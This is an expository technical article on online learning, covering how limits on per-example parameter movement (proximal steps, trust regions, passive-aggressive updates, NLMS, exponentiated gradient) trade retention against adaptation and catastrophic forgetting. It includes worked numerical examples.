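# Limiting how far a model's parameters move per example in online learning, and the trade-off between keeping and adapting

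## Learning one example at a time: retention, adaptation and forgetting

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time and a machine learning model changes after each one. A spam filter that adjusts itself whenever a user marks a message as junk works this way. Batch training instead stores a whole data set and passes over it many times. In its plainest form, an online learner uses each example once and keeps nothing from it except the resulting change to its parameters, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Because the same parameters hold the effects of all earlier examples, updating them for a new example also alters what the model has retained from the old ones.

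One protection against forgetting is a per-step limit, any rule that restricts how far a model's parameters may move in a single update. A tight limit preserves earlier learning but slows adaptation when the data change.

The procedure runs in rounds. At the start of a round the learner has a parameter vector w, which is simply a list of numbers. An input x arrives, also a list of numbers, and the learner computes a prediction from the two. Then the correct answer y becomes known, a loss function turns the discrepancy into a single number, and the learner replaces w with a new vector w′ before the next input arrives. Kulis and Bartlett (2010), in *Implicit Online Learning*, illustrate this with a linear model. Its prediction is w·x (multiply each input by its parameter and add up the results), and its loss is ½(w·x − y)². The gradient, which collects the slope of the loss with respect to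 each parameter, is (w·x − y)x. The learner steps against it:

w′ = w − η(w·x − y)x

The learning rate η is a positive number. The length of the step is η times the size of the error times the length of x, so a badly predicted example moves the parameters further than a well predicted one unless some rule prevents it.

### How a second example spoils the first

Suppose the model has two parameters, both starting at zero. Example A has input (1, 1) and correct answer 2. Example B has input (1, 0) and correct answer 3. A "full step" uses the learning rate that makes the model fit the current example exactly, which is ½ for A and 1 for B.

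| Moment | Parameters | Prediction on A (correct: 2) | Prediction on B (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After a full step on A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Then a full step on B | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Or a half step on B | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |

The full step on B leaves the model as wrong about A as it was before any training. The half step adds half as much error on A, but also removes half as much error on B. For a linear model, an update on B changes the prediction on A by exactly −η × (error on B) × (x_B·x_A). This change in the output on one input, caused by an update on another, is called interference, and it depends on the overlap between the two inputs. If B's input had been (1, −1), whose dot product with A's input (1, 1) is zero, the model could have fitted B completely without changing its prediction on A.

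The parameters (3, −1) fit both A and B, but the step on B missed them because it used only B. If the two examples kept alternating, full steps would still converge to (3, −1), and the error on A just after each step on B would be 2, 1, ½ and so on towards zero. If A stops appearing, the error on A remains.

### Stability, plasticity and catastrophic forgetting

Stability means that a model keeps its performance on what it learned earlier, and plasticity means that it can learn from new examples. The pairing comes from theories of the brain. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the phrase "stability-plasticity dilemma" to his 1980 work on how brains learn quickly without forgetting what they already know. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, make it a design requirement that a recognition system be plastic enough to learn about significant new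 events but stay stable when events are irrelevant or repeated.

Their own answer was a network with one subsystem for familiar inputs and another that detects unfamiliar ones and triggers a search for a new category to put them in. They counted it as an advantage that the network did not need very small changes to its memory, since noise can degrade changes of that size. A per-step limit leads to the same problem if it is tightened far enough.

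Evidence that ordinary neural networks lack stability came a few years later, in 1989. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients through several layers, to train a network on the 17 sums that involve adding one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9). Once it had mastered them, they trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within the first one to five trials on the new sums, to 1% within five more, and to zero by 15 trials. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the first list fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen tried several remedies, including a different learning rate, but none helped enough.

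In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items in sequence, and found that the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones either fell or moved up and down as learning went on.

Catastrophic forgetting is this kind of large, rapid loss of earlier performance caused by training on new data. French attributes it to the weights (a network's parameters) that all inputs share, which also let the network generalise. Grossberg later broadened this explanation in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, arguing that any algorithm can forget in this way if its shared weights follow the error gradient of the current data and ignore past data. The two-parameter model above fits that description, even though it has no hidden layers.

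How bad the forgetting looks depends partly on how it is measured. The early experiments counted a pattern as lost if any output unit was off by more than 0.5. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and found that some networks that had apparently lost everything relearned it very quickly. French adds that later work found cases where the loss was deeper. The 1989 procedure was also harsh, since only two of the 17 old sums, 2+1 and 1+2, stayed in the stream while the new ones repeated. McRae and Hetherington found that in domains with a lot of internal regularity, training on a random sample beforehand eliminated the catastrophic interference. The general problem has persisted, however, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) described deep networks as almost completely lacking the ability to learn continually.

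A task is a stretch of the stream with one data distribution and one goal, so the sums with one and the sums with two are two tasks. Drift is change over time in the data, and therefore in the parameters that would fit them best. It can be abrupt, as at a boundary between tasks, or so slow that the stream has no boundary.

### Regret and the online-learning tradition

A separate line of work arrived at the same tension from the mathematics of prediction. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, wrote that an update has to be "conservative", keeping the information from earlier trials, and "corrective", doing better if the same example came round again. They turned this into a formula. Starting from old parameters s, the algorithm picks new parameters w that approximately minimise

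d(w, s) + ηL(y, w·x)

where d measures the distance from old to new and L is the loss on the current example. With half the squared ordinary distance for d and the squared error for L, the approximate solution is the familiar gradient step. The learning rate, which looks at first like a mere setting for speed, is here the price of an error relative to the price of moving.

Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, developed a family of classifiers that change their parameters as little as possible while correcting the current error. They credit Helmbold, Kivinen and Warmuth (1999), in *Relative loss bounds for single neurons*, with formalising the trade-off between making progress on each round and retaining information from earlier ones.

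This tradition also needed a yardstick. Kivinen and Warmuth assumed nothing about how the answers relate to the inputs. The answers could even be random, and then no method would predict them. So they asked how much worse an algorithm does than the best predictor in some comparison class. The difference is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of a comparator. In the usual form the comparator is the best single parameter vector, chosen with hindsight:

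regret = Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − min_w Σ ℓ_t(w)

Here ℓ_t is the loss in round t, w_t is the vector the learner held in that round, and both sums run over all T rounds. This quantity is called static regret. Dynamic regret uses a comparator that can change during the stream, which makes it a stricter test when the data drift. For convex losses (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one), some algorithms have static regret that grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero.

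These guarantees depend on a well-chosen learning rate, and choosing it can take knowledge that nobody has in advance. With a suitable rate, the loss of gradient descent on a linear model is at most 2(Loss(u) + ‖u‖²X²) for every fixed vector u, where X bounds the length of the inputs. Reducing the factor of 2 to 1 requires estimating, before the first round, the size of the inputs, the size of a good comparator u and its future loss. Kivinen and Warmuth note that overcautious estimates make the bound loose, and estimates that are too low can make it vacuous.

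### Tracking the present or doing well on everything so far

The connectionist experiments measured forgetting by retesting the network on the old sums. Regret counts the loss on each prediction when the learner makes it, so forgetting an old example increases regret only if a similar example appears later. The two measures can therefore rank the same two learners in opposite orders.

Suppose a model has one parameter w, predicts w itself, and uses the same squared loss as before. The correct answer is 0 for the first 1,000 rounds and 1 for the next 1,000, and the model starts at w = 0. With η = 1, the learner copies the last answer, so its only loss is ½, at the switch. The best fixed value, w = ½, has a total loss of 250 over the stream, so the learner's static regret is −249.5. But the learner finishes at w = 1, which gives the wrong answer for every example from the first half. The average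 loss of this final model over all 2,000 examples is 0.25, twice the minimum of 0.125.

With η = 0.001, w rises slowly after the switch and the learner accumulates a running loss of about 216, more than 400 times as much. It ends near w = 0.63, where the average loss over all the examples so far is about 0.134, close to the minimum.

The loose setting is therefore better here for predicting the examples arriving now, and the tight one is better if the model will later be tested on the whole history. Unlike A and B above, the two halves of this stream have no common solution, so any value of w will have some loss on at least one of them.

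Whether a model should keep old learning or adapt depends on its use. Grossberg argues that the motor settings that suited an infant's body should not control an adult's, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "a good property" for that kind of learning. A price forecaster whose market has changed is in a similar position. The addition network, however, needed to keep its earlier learning, because 4+1 is still 5 after a lesson on adding two.

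Even when the only goal is to track a changing target, the loosest limit is often a poor choice because some labels are wrong. Crammer and colleagues point out that one mislabelled example can move the parameters far in the wrong direction and cause several mistakes in later rounds. They ran their softened classifiers on 10,000 synthetic examples with a 2% chance of a wrong label. With the parameter that controls update size set to 100, the error rate dropped quickly but settled at a worse level. At 0.001, progress was slow from the start. The data did not drift, so the large updates hurt accuracy by preventing the noise from averaging out.

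### The length of a step and the distance travelled

A per-step limit bounds how far the parameters move in one update. Displacement measures how far they have moved over many updates, as the distance between the current parameters and a chosen reference point, such as their starting position.

Suppose a model's parameters move 10,000 times, by a step of length 0.01 each time. If all the steps point the same way, the total displacement is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 units. If each step points in an independent random direction, the steps largely cancel, and the same per-step limit gives a typical distance of about 1 unit. This is because the squared lengths add up and the cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared displacement is 10,000 × 0.01² = 1.

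Real streams lie between the random and aligned cases, and a small component in a common direction is enough to bring them close to the aligned case. If a tenth of each step's length lies along one common direction and the rest is random, the common part moves the parameters 10 units in 10,000 steps, while the random part moves them only about 1. The common part grows in proportion to the number of steps and the random part with its square root, so in this example the common part becomes the larger one after about 100 steps.

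In a linear model, one step of length 0.01 can change the prediction on example A by at most 0.01 times the length of A's input, or about 0.014. A per-step limit therefore protects well against a single bad example, but poorly against 10,000 examples that all push the parameters in the same direction, which could move the prediction on A by as much as 141. The limit also sets a minimum time for adaptation. If the best parameters jump 5 units away, reaching them takes at least 500 steps, however clear the evidence.

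Limiting displacement itself requires an anchor, a stored set of earlier parameters to measure it from. Even then, distance is only a rough proxy for forgetting in a neural network. French describes "weight cliffs", regions of weight space where a small move radically disrupts earlier learning. Linear models have a simple bound on how much an old prediction can change per unit of distance, but neural networks have no equally simple one.

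## Choosing the form of the limit: penalty, constraint or cap

For a linear model, a bound on how far the parameters move also bounds how much any old prediction can change. The update can limit this movement in several ways. One rule adds a penalty for distance to the loss on the new example. Another forbids any step longer than a fixed radius. A third takes the shortest step that gives a confident correct answer on the new example. These rules often agree when the error is small and the input is of ordinary size. They differ when the input is very large or very small, when the error is large, or when the label is wrong.

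### A price on distance

Kivinen and Warmuth's formula, which adds the distance moved to η times the loss, is a price of this kind, but their algorithms minimise it only approximately. The proximal update minimises it exactly. With half the squared ordinary distance, the new parameters w′ are the vector v that minimises

½‖v − w‖² + ηℓ(v)

where ‖v − w‖ is the length of the step and ℓ is the loss on the current example. At the minimum the gradient of this sum is zero, which gives

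w′ = w − η∇ℓ(w′)

The proximal step differs from an ordinary gradient step only in using the gradient at w′, where the step ends, instead of at w, where it starts. Because w′ appears on both sides of the equation, the literature also calls the proximal step an implicit update and the ordinary step an explicit one.

Replacing the loss in the same formula with its tangent at w gives the explicit step. The tangent keeps falling in a straight line, even below zero, so it does not account for a step going too far. A squared loss flattens as the error shrinks, which makes the implicit step shorter.

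On the squared loss ½(w·x − y)² the difference is easy to calculate. Write e for the error before the step and e′ for the error after it. The implicit update is w′ = w − ηe′x. Taking the dot product with x and subtracting y gives e′ = e − η‖x‖²e′, so

e′ = e / (1 + η‖x‖²)

The explicit step gives e′ = (1 − η‖x‖²)e instead. With η = 0.1 and ‖x‖² = 25, the explicit step multiplies the error by −1.5 and the implicit step multiplies it by 0.286. The explicit step overshoots and leaves a larger error with the opposite sign, and ten such steps on the same example would make the error nearly 58 times larger. The implicit step cannot overshoot at any positive η. Kulis and Bartlett describe it as the explicit step with a modified learning rate, η/(1 + η‖x‖²), which is smaller for larger inputs.

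The price on distance also guarantees something about the length of the step. Staying at w costs ηℓ(w), since the distance is zero. The minimiser w′ cannot cost more than that, so ½‖w′ − w‖² + ηℓ(w′) ≤ ηℓ(w). If the loss is never negative, the second term on the left can only help, and

‖w′ − w‖ ≤ √(2ηℓ(w))

*Temporal Variability in Implicit Online Learning* (Campolongo and Orabona, 2020) proves the underlying inequality for a wider family of distance measures. The argument does not need a convex loss, so it also holds for a neural network, as long as the search for w′ ends at a point where the objective is no higher than at w.

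This limit grows with the square root of the loss, so a loss 100 times as large allows a step 10 times as long. Explicit steps are not guaranteed to stay within it. In the example above, the explicit step has length 0.5|e|, which exceeds the limit of 0.316|e|, while the implicit step has length 0.143|e|.

### A fixed radius

The alternative is to minimise ℓ(v) over all v with ‖v − w‖ ≤ ρ, which is a ball around the current parameters w and the simplest trust region. The limit ρ does not depend on the loss, so it is the same whether the label is right or wrong.

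The two forms are closely related, and the link between them is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that measures how fast the best achievable loss would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. When the radius is what stops the step, the solution satisfies

∇ℓ(w′) + (μ/ρ)(w′ − w) = 0

where μ is the multiplier. The proximal solution satisfies ∇ℓ(w′) + (1/η)(w′ − w) = 0. The two conditions are identical when η = ρ/μ. For convex losses, then, every proximal step also solves a trust-region problem, namely the one whose radius is the distance the step happened to cover, and every trust-region step that reaches its boundary is a proximal step for some η.

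But μ equals the steepness of the loss at the new point, ‖∇ℓ(w′)‖, which differs between examples, so a fixed η gives each example a different radius, η‖∇ℓ(w′)‖. With η = 0.1 and ‖x‖² = 25 again, the proximal step has length 0.143 for an error of 1 and 1.43 for an error of 10. A fixed radius of 0.143 would give the same step on the first example, but on the second it would reduce the error only to about 9.3, whereas the proximal step reduces it to 2.9. For the proximal step on the second example to have length 0.143, η would have to drop to about 0.003.

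The proximal step suits streams where large errors usually come from a change in the world, because it responds faster. The radius protects better when they usually come from a faulty sensor or a wrong label. For small errors, the proximal step gives better protection. With an error of 0.5, the radius of 0.143 allows a complete correction, so the learner copies any noise in the answer, whereas the proximal step leaves 29% of the error in place.

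Rescaling the loss also changes how far a given η lets the parameters move, whereas a radius sets the same maximum distance at any loss scale. For example, summing the loss over ten outputs instead of averaging multiplies it by 10, which has the same effect as making η ten times as large.

### The smallest change that fits the example

The passive-aggressive (PA) algorithm of Crammer and colleagues swaps the roles of loss and distance by minimising how far the parameters move, subject to the constraint that they fit the new example well.

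The basic passive-aggressive (PA) algorithm handles classification with labels y = +1 or −1, where the model predicts the sign of w·x. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. The hinge loss ℓ is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin is at least 1. For each example, PA replaces the current parameters w with the v that minimises ½‖v − w‖² subject to ℓ(v) = 0. If the loss is already zero, the parameters stay where they are, which is the passive part of the name. Otherwise they move just far enough to bring the loss on that example to zero.

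The solution again comes from a Lagrange multiplier, here τ. Setting the gradient of ½‖v − w‖² + τ(1 − y(v·x)) to zero gives v = w + τyx, so the step runs along the input. This makes sense because any sideways movement would add distance without changing the prediction on x. A step of this form raises the margin by τ‖x‖², and the shortfall is ℓ, so

τ = ℓ / ‖x‖²

The same division by ‖x‖² appears in normalised least mean squares, a classic filter from signal processing. The step has length τ‖x‖ = ℓ/‖x‖.

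PA has no learning rate to choose. It moves the parameters only as far as needed to fit the current example, but that distance has no upper limit. For example, if an input has length 0.05 and a loss of 1, PA moves the parameters by 20 units.

Crammer and colleagues soften the constraint by allowing some leftover loss, the slack ξ, and charging for it. PA-I adds Cξ to the objective and PA-II adds Cξ². The constant C is the "aggressiveness parameter", and a larger C means larger updates. Since the step still has the form τyx, only τ remains to be found. For PA-I the total cost, as long as some loss is left, is

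½τ²‖x‖² + C(ℓ − τ‖x‖²)

Its slope in τ is ‖x‖²(τ − C), so the cost falls until τ reaches C, unless the loss reaches zero first. For PA-II the cost is ½τ²‖x‖² + C(ℓ − τ‖x‖²)², and setting its slope to zero gives a damped version of the PA formula. The results are:

- PA-I: τ = min(C, ℓ/‖x‖²)
- PA-II: τ = ℓ / (‖x‖² + 1/(2C))

PA-I is the proximal update for the hinge loss with η = C, and PA-II is the proximal update for half the squared hinge loss with η = 2C. PA-II multiplies the hinge loss on the current example by 1/(1 + 2C‖x‖²), just as the implicit step above shrank the squared-loss error. Both become plain PA as C grows without limit.

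For example, let w = (0.2, −0.1), x = (3, 4) and y = +1. The margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the hinge loss is 0.8. The input has length 5.

| Update | τ | Distance moved | New parameters | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | 0.032 | 0.16 | (0.296, 0.028) | 1 |
| PA-I, C = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | (0.23, −0.06) | 0.45 |
| PA-II, C = 0.01 | 0.0107 | 0.053 | (0.232, −0.057) | 0.467 |
| PA-I, C = 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.16 | (0.296, 0.028) | 1 |
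| PA-II, C = 0.1 | 0.0267 | 0.133 | (0.28, 0.007) | 0.867 |
| Explicit gradient step, η = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.3) | 2.7 |

At C = 0.1 the cap in PA-I has no effect, because a τ of 0.032 is enough to fit the example. The explicit step at the same setting moves the parameters more than three times as far as necessary to fit it.

PA-I caps the multiplier τ at C, which does not set a fixed limit on the length of the step. A capped step has length C‖x‖, so it is longer for longer inputs. No step is longer than ℓ/‖x‖, the length needed to fit the example, so for a given loss ℓ the longest possible step is √(Cℓ), which occurs when ‖x‖² = ℓ/C. With C = 0.01 and a loss of 0.8, the longest step is 0.089, for an input of length about 8.9. Capping τ at ρ/‖x‖ instead limits every step to a radius ρ. If every input has length 1, the two caps are the same and C is the radius.

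### What plain PA guarantees when one model fits everything

Suppose some fixed vector u has a margin of at least 1 on every example in the stream. Data of this kind are separable. If PA starts from zero and no input is longer than R, its total squared loss satisfies

Σ ℓ_t² ≤ ‖u‖²R²

The proof tracks the squared distance from w to u. Expanding the square for a step of τyx gives

‖w − u‖² − ‖w′ − u‖² = 2τ(y(u·x) − y(w·x)) − τ²‖x‖²

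The margin of u is at least 1 and the margin of w is 1 − ℓ, so the bracket is at least ℓ. Putting in τ = ℓ/‖x‖² makes the right-hand side at least 2ℓ²/‖x‖² − ℓ²/‖x‖² = ℓ²/‖x‖². Every update therefore brings w closer to u by at least that much in squared distance. The squared distance starts at ‖u‖² and cannot fall below zero, so

Σ ℓ_t²/‖x_t‖² ≤ ‖u‖²

and since each ‖x_t‖² is at most R², the loss bound follows. A wrong prediction always has a loss of at least 1, which means that PA makes at most ‖u‖²R² mistakes, however long the stream.

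The line before the final result also bounds movement. Each term ℓ_t²/‖x_t‖² is the square of a PA step length, so the squared step lengths over the whole stream add up to at most ‖u‖². If ‖u‖ = 2, PA can take at most four steps of length 1 or greater, and at most 400 of length 0.1 or greater. w is also never further from u than it was at the start, so its displacement from zero is at most 2‖u‖. Ten thousand steps of length 0.01 in the same direction would move the parameters 100 units, which is possible only if ‖u‖ is at least 50.

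Plain PA doesn't need a cap on separable data, even though any single step may be long. Its guarantee requires one u that fits every example, and drift or a single wrong label breaks that condition.

### Wrong labels and the case for a cap

In the worked example, PA reached the parameters (0.296, 0.028), which give the input (3, 4) a score of exactly 1. If the same input then arrives with the wrong label, −1, the hinge loss is 2 and PA moves the parameters by 0.4, two and a half times as far as the original correction. The score falls to −1, so the model misclassifies this input, and the next correct label triggers another step of 0.4 to reverse the change. Starting from the same parameters with the same wrong label, PA-I with C = 0.01 moves them by 0.05 and leaves the score at 0.75, while PA-II with C = 0.01 moves them by 0.133 and leaves it at 0.333.

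A wrong label does more harm the more confident the model was in the right answer. If the score had been 5, the wrong label would have produced a loss of 6, and PA would have moved the weights 1.2 units. PA-II would have moved them 0.4 units. PA-I would still have moved them 0.05 units, because its capped step does not grow with the loss. PA-I is therefore the safer of the two softened forms against wrong labels, since PA-II's step is smaller than PA's but still grows with the loss.

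If one input kept recurring and 10% of its labels were wrong at random, PA would always predict the last label it was given. Its prediction would disagree with the next label in 18% of rounds (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), against 10% for a model that always predicted the majority label. PA-I with C = 0.01 would need four wrong labels in a row to bring a margin of 1 down to zero on this input. It would be just as slow to adapt if the correct label changed, whereas PA would need only one example.

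The mathematics locates the problem in the multiplier. When u cannot fit every example, write ℓ*_t for the loss of u in round t. The progress towards u in that round is then at least τ(2ℓ − τ‖x‖² − 2ℓ*), so a bad label can push w away from u by an amount that depends on τℓ*. In plain PA, τ has no ceiling. In PA-I it is at most C, which limits the total harm over the stream to 2CΣℓ*_t. From this Crammer and colleagues derive a bound on the number of mistakes M that PA-I makes, valid for any u:

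M ≤ max(R², 1/C) · (‖u‖² + 2CΣℓ*_t)

The factor in front appears because the loss on a mistake is at least 1, so each mistake adds at least min(C, 1/R²) to the sum of τℓ.

For C below 1/R² the bound equals ‖u‖²/C + 2Σℓ*_t, and lowering C further only makes it worse. For C above 1/R² it equals R²‖u‖² + 2CR²Σℓ*_t, and raising C multiplies the cost of noise. Its smallest value is therefore at C = 1/R², however noisy the labels are. That makes it a poor guide to how much smaller C should be in noisy data. The bound for PA-II, which limits the total squared loss, does respond to noise. It is

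Σ ℓ_t² ≤ (R² + 1/(2C)) · (‖u‖² + 2CΣ(ℓ*_t)²)

and it is smallest when C = ‖u‖/(2R√Σ(ℓ*_t)²). With a steady rate of wrong labels the sum under the root grows in proportion to the length of the stream, so the best C falls as one over the square root of that length. Using this formula requires knowing ‖u‖ and its future loss in advance.

In the experiments, values of C smaller than 1/R² worked well on noisy data. Crammer and colleagues drew 4,000 points from two overlapping clouds, one for each class, and repeated this ten times. They either added random noise to the inputs or flipped each label with a probability of up to 0.3. With little noise, all three algorithms made a similar number of errors. With more noise, PA-I and PA-II at C = 0.001 did better than plain PA and about as well as each other. The inputs have an average squared length of about 4.2 before any noise, so 1/R² is at most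 0.24, far above 0.001. The bound has to cover the worst possible order of examples, while random noise partly cancels out if the steps are small enough.

They also varied C with 0%, 10% and 20% of the labels flipped. At very small C the loss was high at all three noise levels, and as C increased the losses separated. As a rule of thumb, they recommend a small C when the data are noisy. The choice between PA, PA-I and PA-II can also make little difference. On two standard sets of handwritten digits, they set C to 100 and found PA and PA-II virtually indistinguishable from PA-I, with similar results for any larger C. They had scaled the inputs to an average squared length of 1, so a cap that high would rarely have had any effect.

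### What implicit updates gain

The clearest gain from implicit steps is tolerance of a badly chosen η. Kulis and Bartlett generated inputs with 20 random components between −0.5 and 0.5, set η = 1/√t, and then multiplied the inputs by 2 and by 2.5 without changing η. As the scale grew, explicit steps made larger errors in the early rounds, and the gap in total loss between explicit and implicit steps widened. This happens because explicit steps enlarge the error whenever η‖x‖² is above 2. At the original scale, a typical ‖x‖² is about 1.7, so η‖x‖² never reaches 2 for a typical input. At scale 2.5, a typical ‖x‖² is about 10.4, and η‖x‖² stays above 2 for about the first 27 rounds.

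*Step-Size Stability in Stochastic Optimization* (Schaipp, Gower and Taylor, 2026) bounds the final excess loss for convex losses. One part of the bound shrinks as η grows, because larger steps reach the solution sooner, and the other measures the damage done by steps that are too large. For explicit steps the damage term is ½η‖g‖² per step, where g is the gradient, and it grows with η without limit. For proximal steps it is at most the smaller of that value and the largest possible decrease in the loss on the current example. In a linear regression where one model could fit every data point, proximal steps still worked reasonably well at η = 100, while explicit steps began to fail at about 0.03.

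This advantage shrank when the targets contained added noise, so that no model could fit them all. Each small batch could still be fitted perfectly on its own, and a proximal step with a large η nearly does so. Implicit updates prevent divergence, but a huge η turns them into plain PA, which fits every wrong target exactly. In noisy data, the size of η matters as much as before, though a bad choice does less harm.

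The gain in regret is smaller. Campolongo and Orabona show that implicit updates have the same worst-case guarantee as explicit ones, since the two coincide when the loss is linear. They also show that implicit updates have a better guarantee when the loss functions change little from round to round. With a constant η, their static regret is then at most a constant plus the total change in the losses, a bound that explicit updates cannot match for convex losses in general. In a typical stream of single examples, however, the loss function changes every round because the example does, even without drift. The total change therefore grows with the length of the stream, and the advantage in the guarantee disappears.

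### What they cost to compute

For a linear model the cost is low. With ordinary distance, the implicit step for the squared, absolute and hinge losses has an explicit formula. For other losses, the step still runs along x, so the learner only has to find one number, the new score. With the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, the new margin m′ satisfies

m′ = m + η‖x‖² / (1 + e^(m′))

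With m = 0.2, η = 0.1 and ‖x‖² = 25, trying a few values gives m′ ≈ 0.915, whereas the explicit step gives 1.325. Kulis and Bartlett report that such searches usually need only a few evaluations, so the running time still grows linearly with the number of parameters, as it does for a gradient step.

A related method that takes less computation is the importance-weight-aware update, which Karampatziakis and Langford proposed in 2011. It replaces one gradient step with infinitely many infinitesimal ones on the same example. On the squared loss this multiplies the error by e^(−η‖x‖²), or 0.082 in the running example, so it also cannot overshoot. Chen and Orabona (2023), in *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates*, show that these updates are approximate proximal steps, exact for the hinge loss, and prove a better regret bound for them than for explicit steps. The updates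 are part of the default optimiser in Vowpal Wabbit, a library for large-scale learning.

Using the true loss takes a lot of computation when the step no longer reduces to finding one unknown number. Chen and Orabona say in their other paper of that year, *Generalized Implicit Follow-The-Regularized-Leader*, that methods using the full loss have a big practical advantage but require more computation. The proximal step has no closed form for a deep network, so each example would require its own optimisation.

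Part of the benefit is available without that cost. Asi and Duchi (2019), in *The importance of better models in stochastic optimization*, show that it is enough to replace the tangent with a slightly better approximation that never falls below zero, the lowest value the loss can take. Gower, Blondel and colleagues (2022), in *Cutting Some Slack for SGD with Adaptive Polyak Stepsizes*, trace this kind of step back to PA. If PA's constraint applies to the tangent of the loss, the solution for any differentiable model is

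w′ = w − (ℓ(w)/‖∇ℓ(w)‖²)∇ℓ(w)

which optimisation researchers know as a Polyak step. Capping the fraction at a constant λ gives the counterpart of PA-I, and adding 1/λ to the denominator gives a counterpart of PA-II. Without a cap the step can be enormous where the gradient is almost zero but the loss is not. With one, λ needs as much care as a learning rate: too small and the learner stalls, too large and it can diverge.

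Schaipp and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on batches of photographs. Capped Polyak steps worked well up to η ≈ 10, while explicit steps got worse from η ≈ 1. The capped step depends on a good estimate of the lowest possible loss. In a regression whose true minimum was zero, setting that estimate to −2 removed the capped step's entire advantage.

Gower and colleagues also propose a version for data that no model can fit completely. It keeps a running estimate of how much loss to tolerate. When the loss on the current example is far enough below that estimate, the parameters do not move and the estimate falls.

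## Choosing how movement is measured

The penalty, the radius and the smallest-change rule all measure a step by its Euclidean length, which is a poor guide to how much the step changes the model's predictions. In a linear model, a step of length 0.1 along the input x changes the prediction on x by 0.1‖x‖, which is 0.1 for an input of length 1 and 10 for an input of length 100. Recording an input's sensor readings in centimetres instead of metres makes the input 100 times longer.

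In a neural network, the same change to a parameter can have very different effects on the output, depending on the current parameter values. For example, a two-layer network with output a·b·x computes the same function at (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). At (1, 1), with x = 1, raising either parameter by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. At (10, 0.1), raising a by 0.1 raises the output by 0.01, and raising b by 0.1 raises it by 1. In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) argue that a step size in parameter units gives no predictable change in output. The problem is worst when the model learns from one example at a time, because nothing averages out the steps that are too large.

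### A fixed change in the output

One remedy is to choose the change in the output first and then find the shortest step that produces it. Let e = w·x − y be the error of a linear model, and suppose the learner wants to remove a fraction μ of it. As with the passive-aggressive update, the shortest such step runs along x. A step of −cx changes the prediction by −c‖x‖². Setting this equal to −μe gives

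w′ = w − μ(e/‖x‖²)x

This is normalised least mean squares (NLMS). The error on the current example after the step is (1 − μ)e at any input scale, so it shrinks for every μ between 0 and 2. For a plain gradient step, the upper limit on the step size depends on the inputs. *On Data-Selective Learning* (2019) gives this limit as 2 divided by the average squared length of the inputs, in the notation used here. It also adds a small constant δ to the NLMS denominator, making it ‖x‖² + δ, so that a tiny input cannot cause a huge step.

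The method goes back to Nagumo and Noda's *A learning method for system identification* (1967). They wanted to estimate the parameters of a linear system while it was running, and they designed the method for random, nonstationary inputs and slowly varying parameters.

The implicit step is NLMS with μ = 1 and δ = 1/η, because dividing the top and bottom of its effective learning rate, η/(1 + η‖x‖²), by η gives 1/(‖x‖² + 1/η). δ therefore also sets the strength of a penalty on how far the parameters move. With δ = 10, the update removes 71% of the error on an input of length 5 and 0.025% on an input of length 0.05.

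Normalising also changes which parameters the learner settles on when no single model fits everything. Suppose a one-parameter model sees two examples equally often: input 1 with answer 1, and input 10 with answer 0. Small gradient steps settle near w = 0.01, where the two squared errors add up to 0.99. Small NLMS steps settle near w = 0.5, where they add up to 25.25. The difference arises because dividing by ‖x‖² removes the extra weight that least squares gives to large inputs. If one linear rule produces all the answers, both methods have the same solution. Kivinen and Warmuth single out the normalised step for this case. Sharifnassab and colleagues, who extend the idea to deep networks, accept the reweighting because their targets keep moving, so there is no fixed solution to distort.

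### Relative entropy and multiplicative steps

Some models have parameters that are proportions, such as the weights a forecaster gives to several other forecasts. They are never negative and add up to 1. For such weights Kivinen and Warmuth replace squared distance with relative entropy:

d(v, w) = Σ v_i ln(v_i/w_i)

Changing a weight by a given amount incurs a larger penalty when the weight is small. Each weight's share of the penalty can be written as v ln(v/w) − v + w, where w is the old weight and v is the new one, without changing the total. Raising a weight by 0.01 then adds about 0.0001 to the penalty if the weight starts at 0.50, but about 0.016, over 160 times as much, if it starts at 0.001.

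To find the update, replace the loss with its tangent, whose slope in weight i is g_i, and minimise d(v, w) + ηΣg_i v_i with the weights still adding up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier γ for that condition, ln(v_i/w_i) + 1 + ηg_i + γ = 0 for every i, so

v_i = w_i e^(−ηg_i) / Σ_j w_j e^(−ηg_j)

Measuring movement by relative entropy leads to the exponentiated-gradient update, which multiplies each weight by a factor, whereas gradient descent adds an amount to it. *Online Learning* (2019) proves that relative entropy is at least half the square of Σ|v_i − w_i|, the total absolute change in the weights. A relative-entropy limit of 0.005 therefore keeps the total change to 0.1 or less. If every input to a linear model lies between −1 and 1, no prediction can then change by more than 0.1, however many inputs the model has. With 10,000 such inputs, a Euclidean limit of 0.1 allows a prediction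 to change by up to 0.1 × √10,000 = 10.

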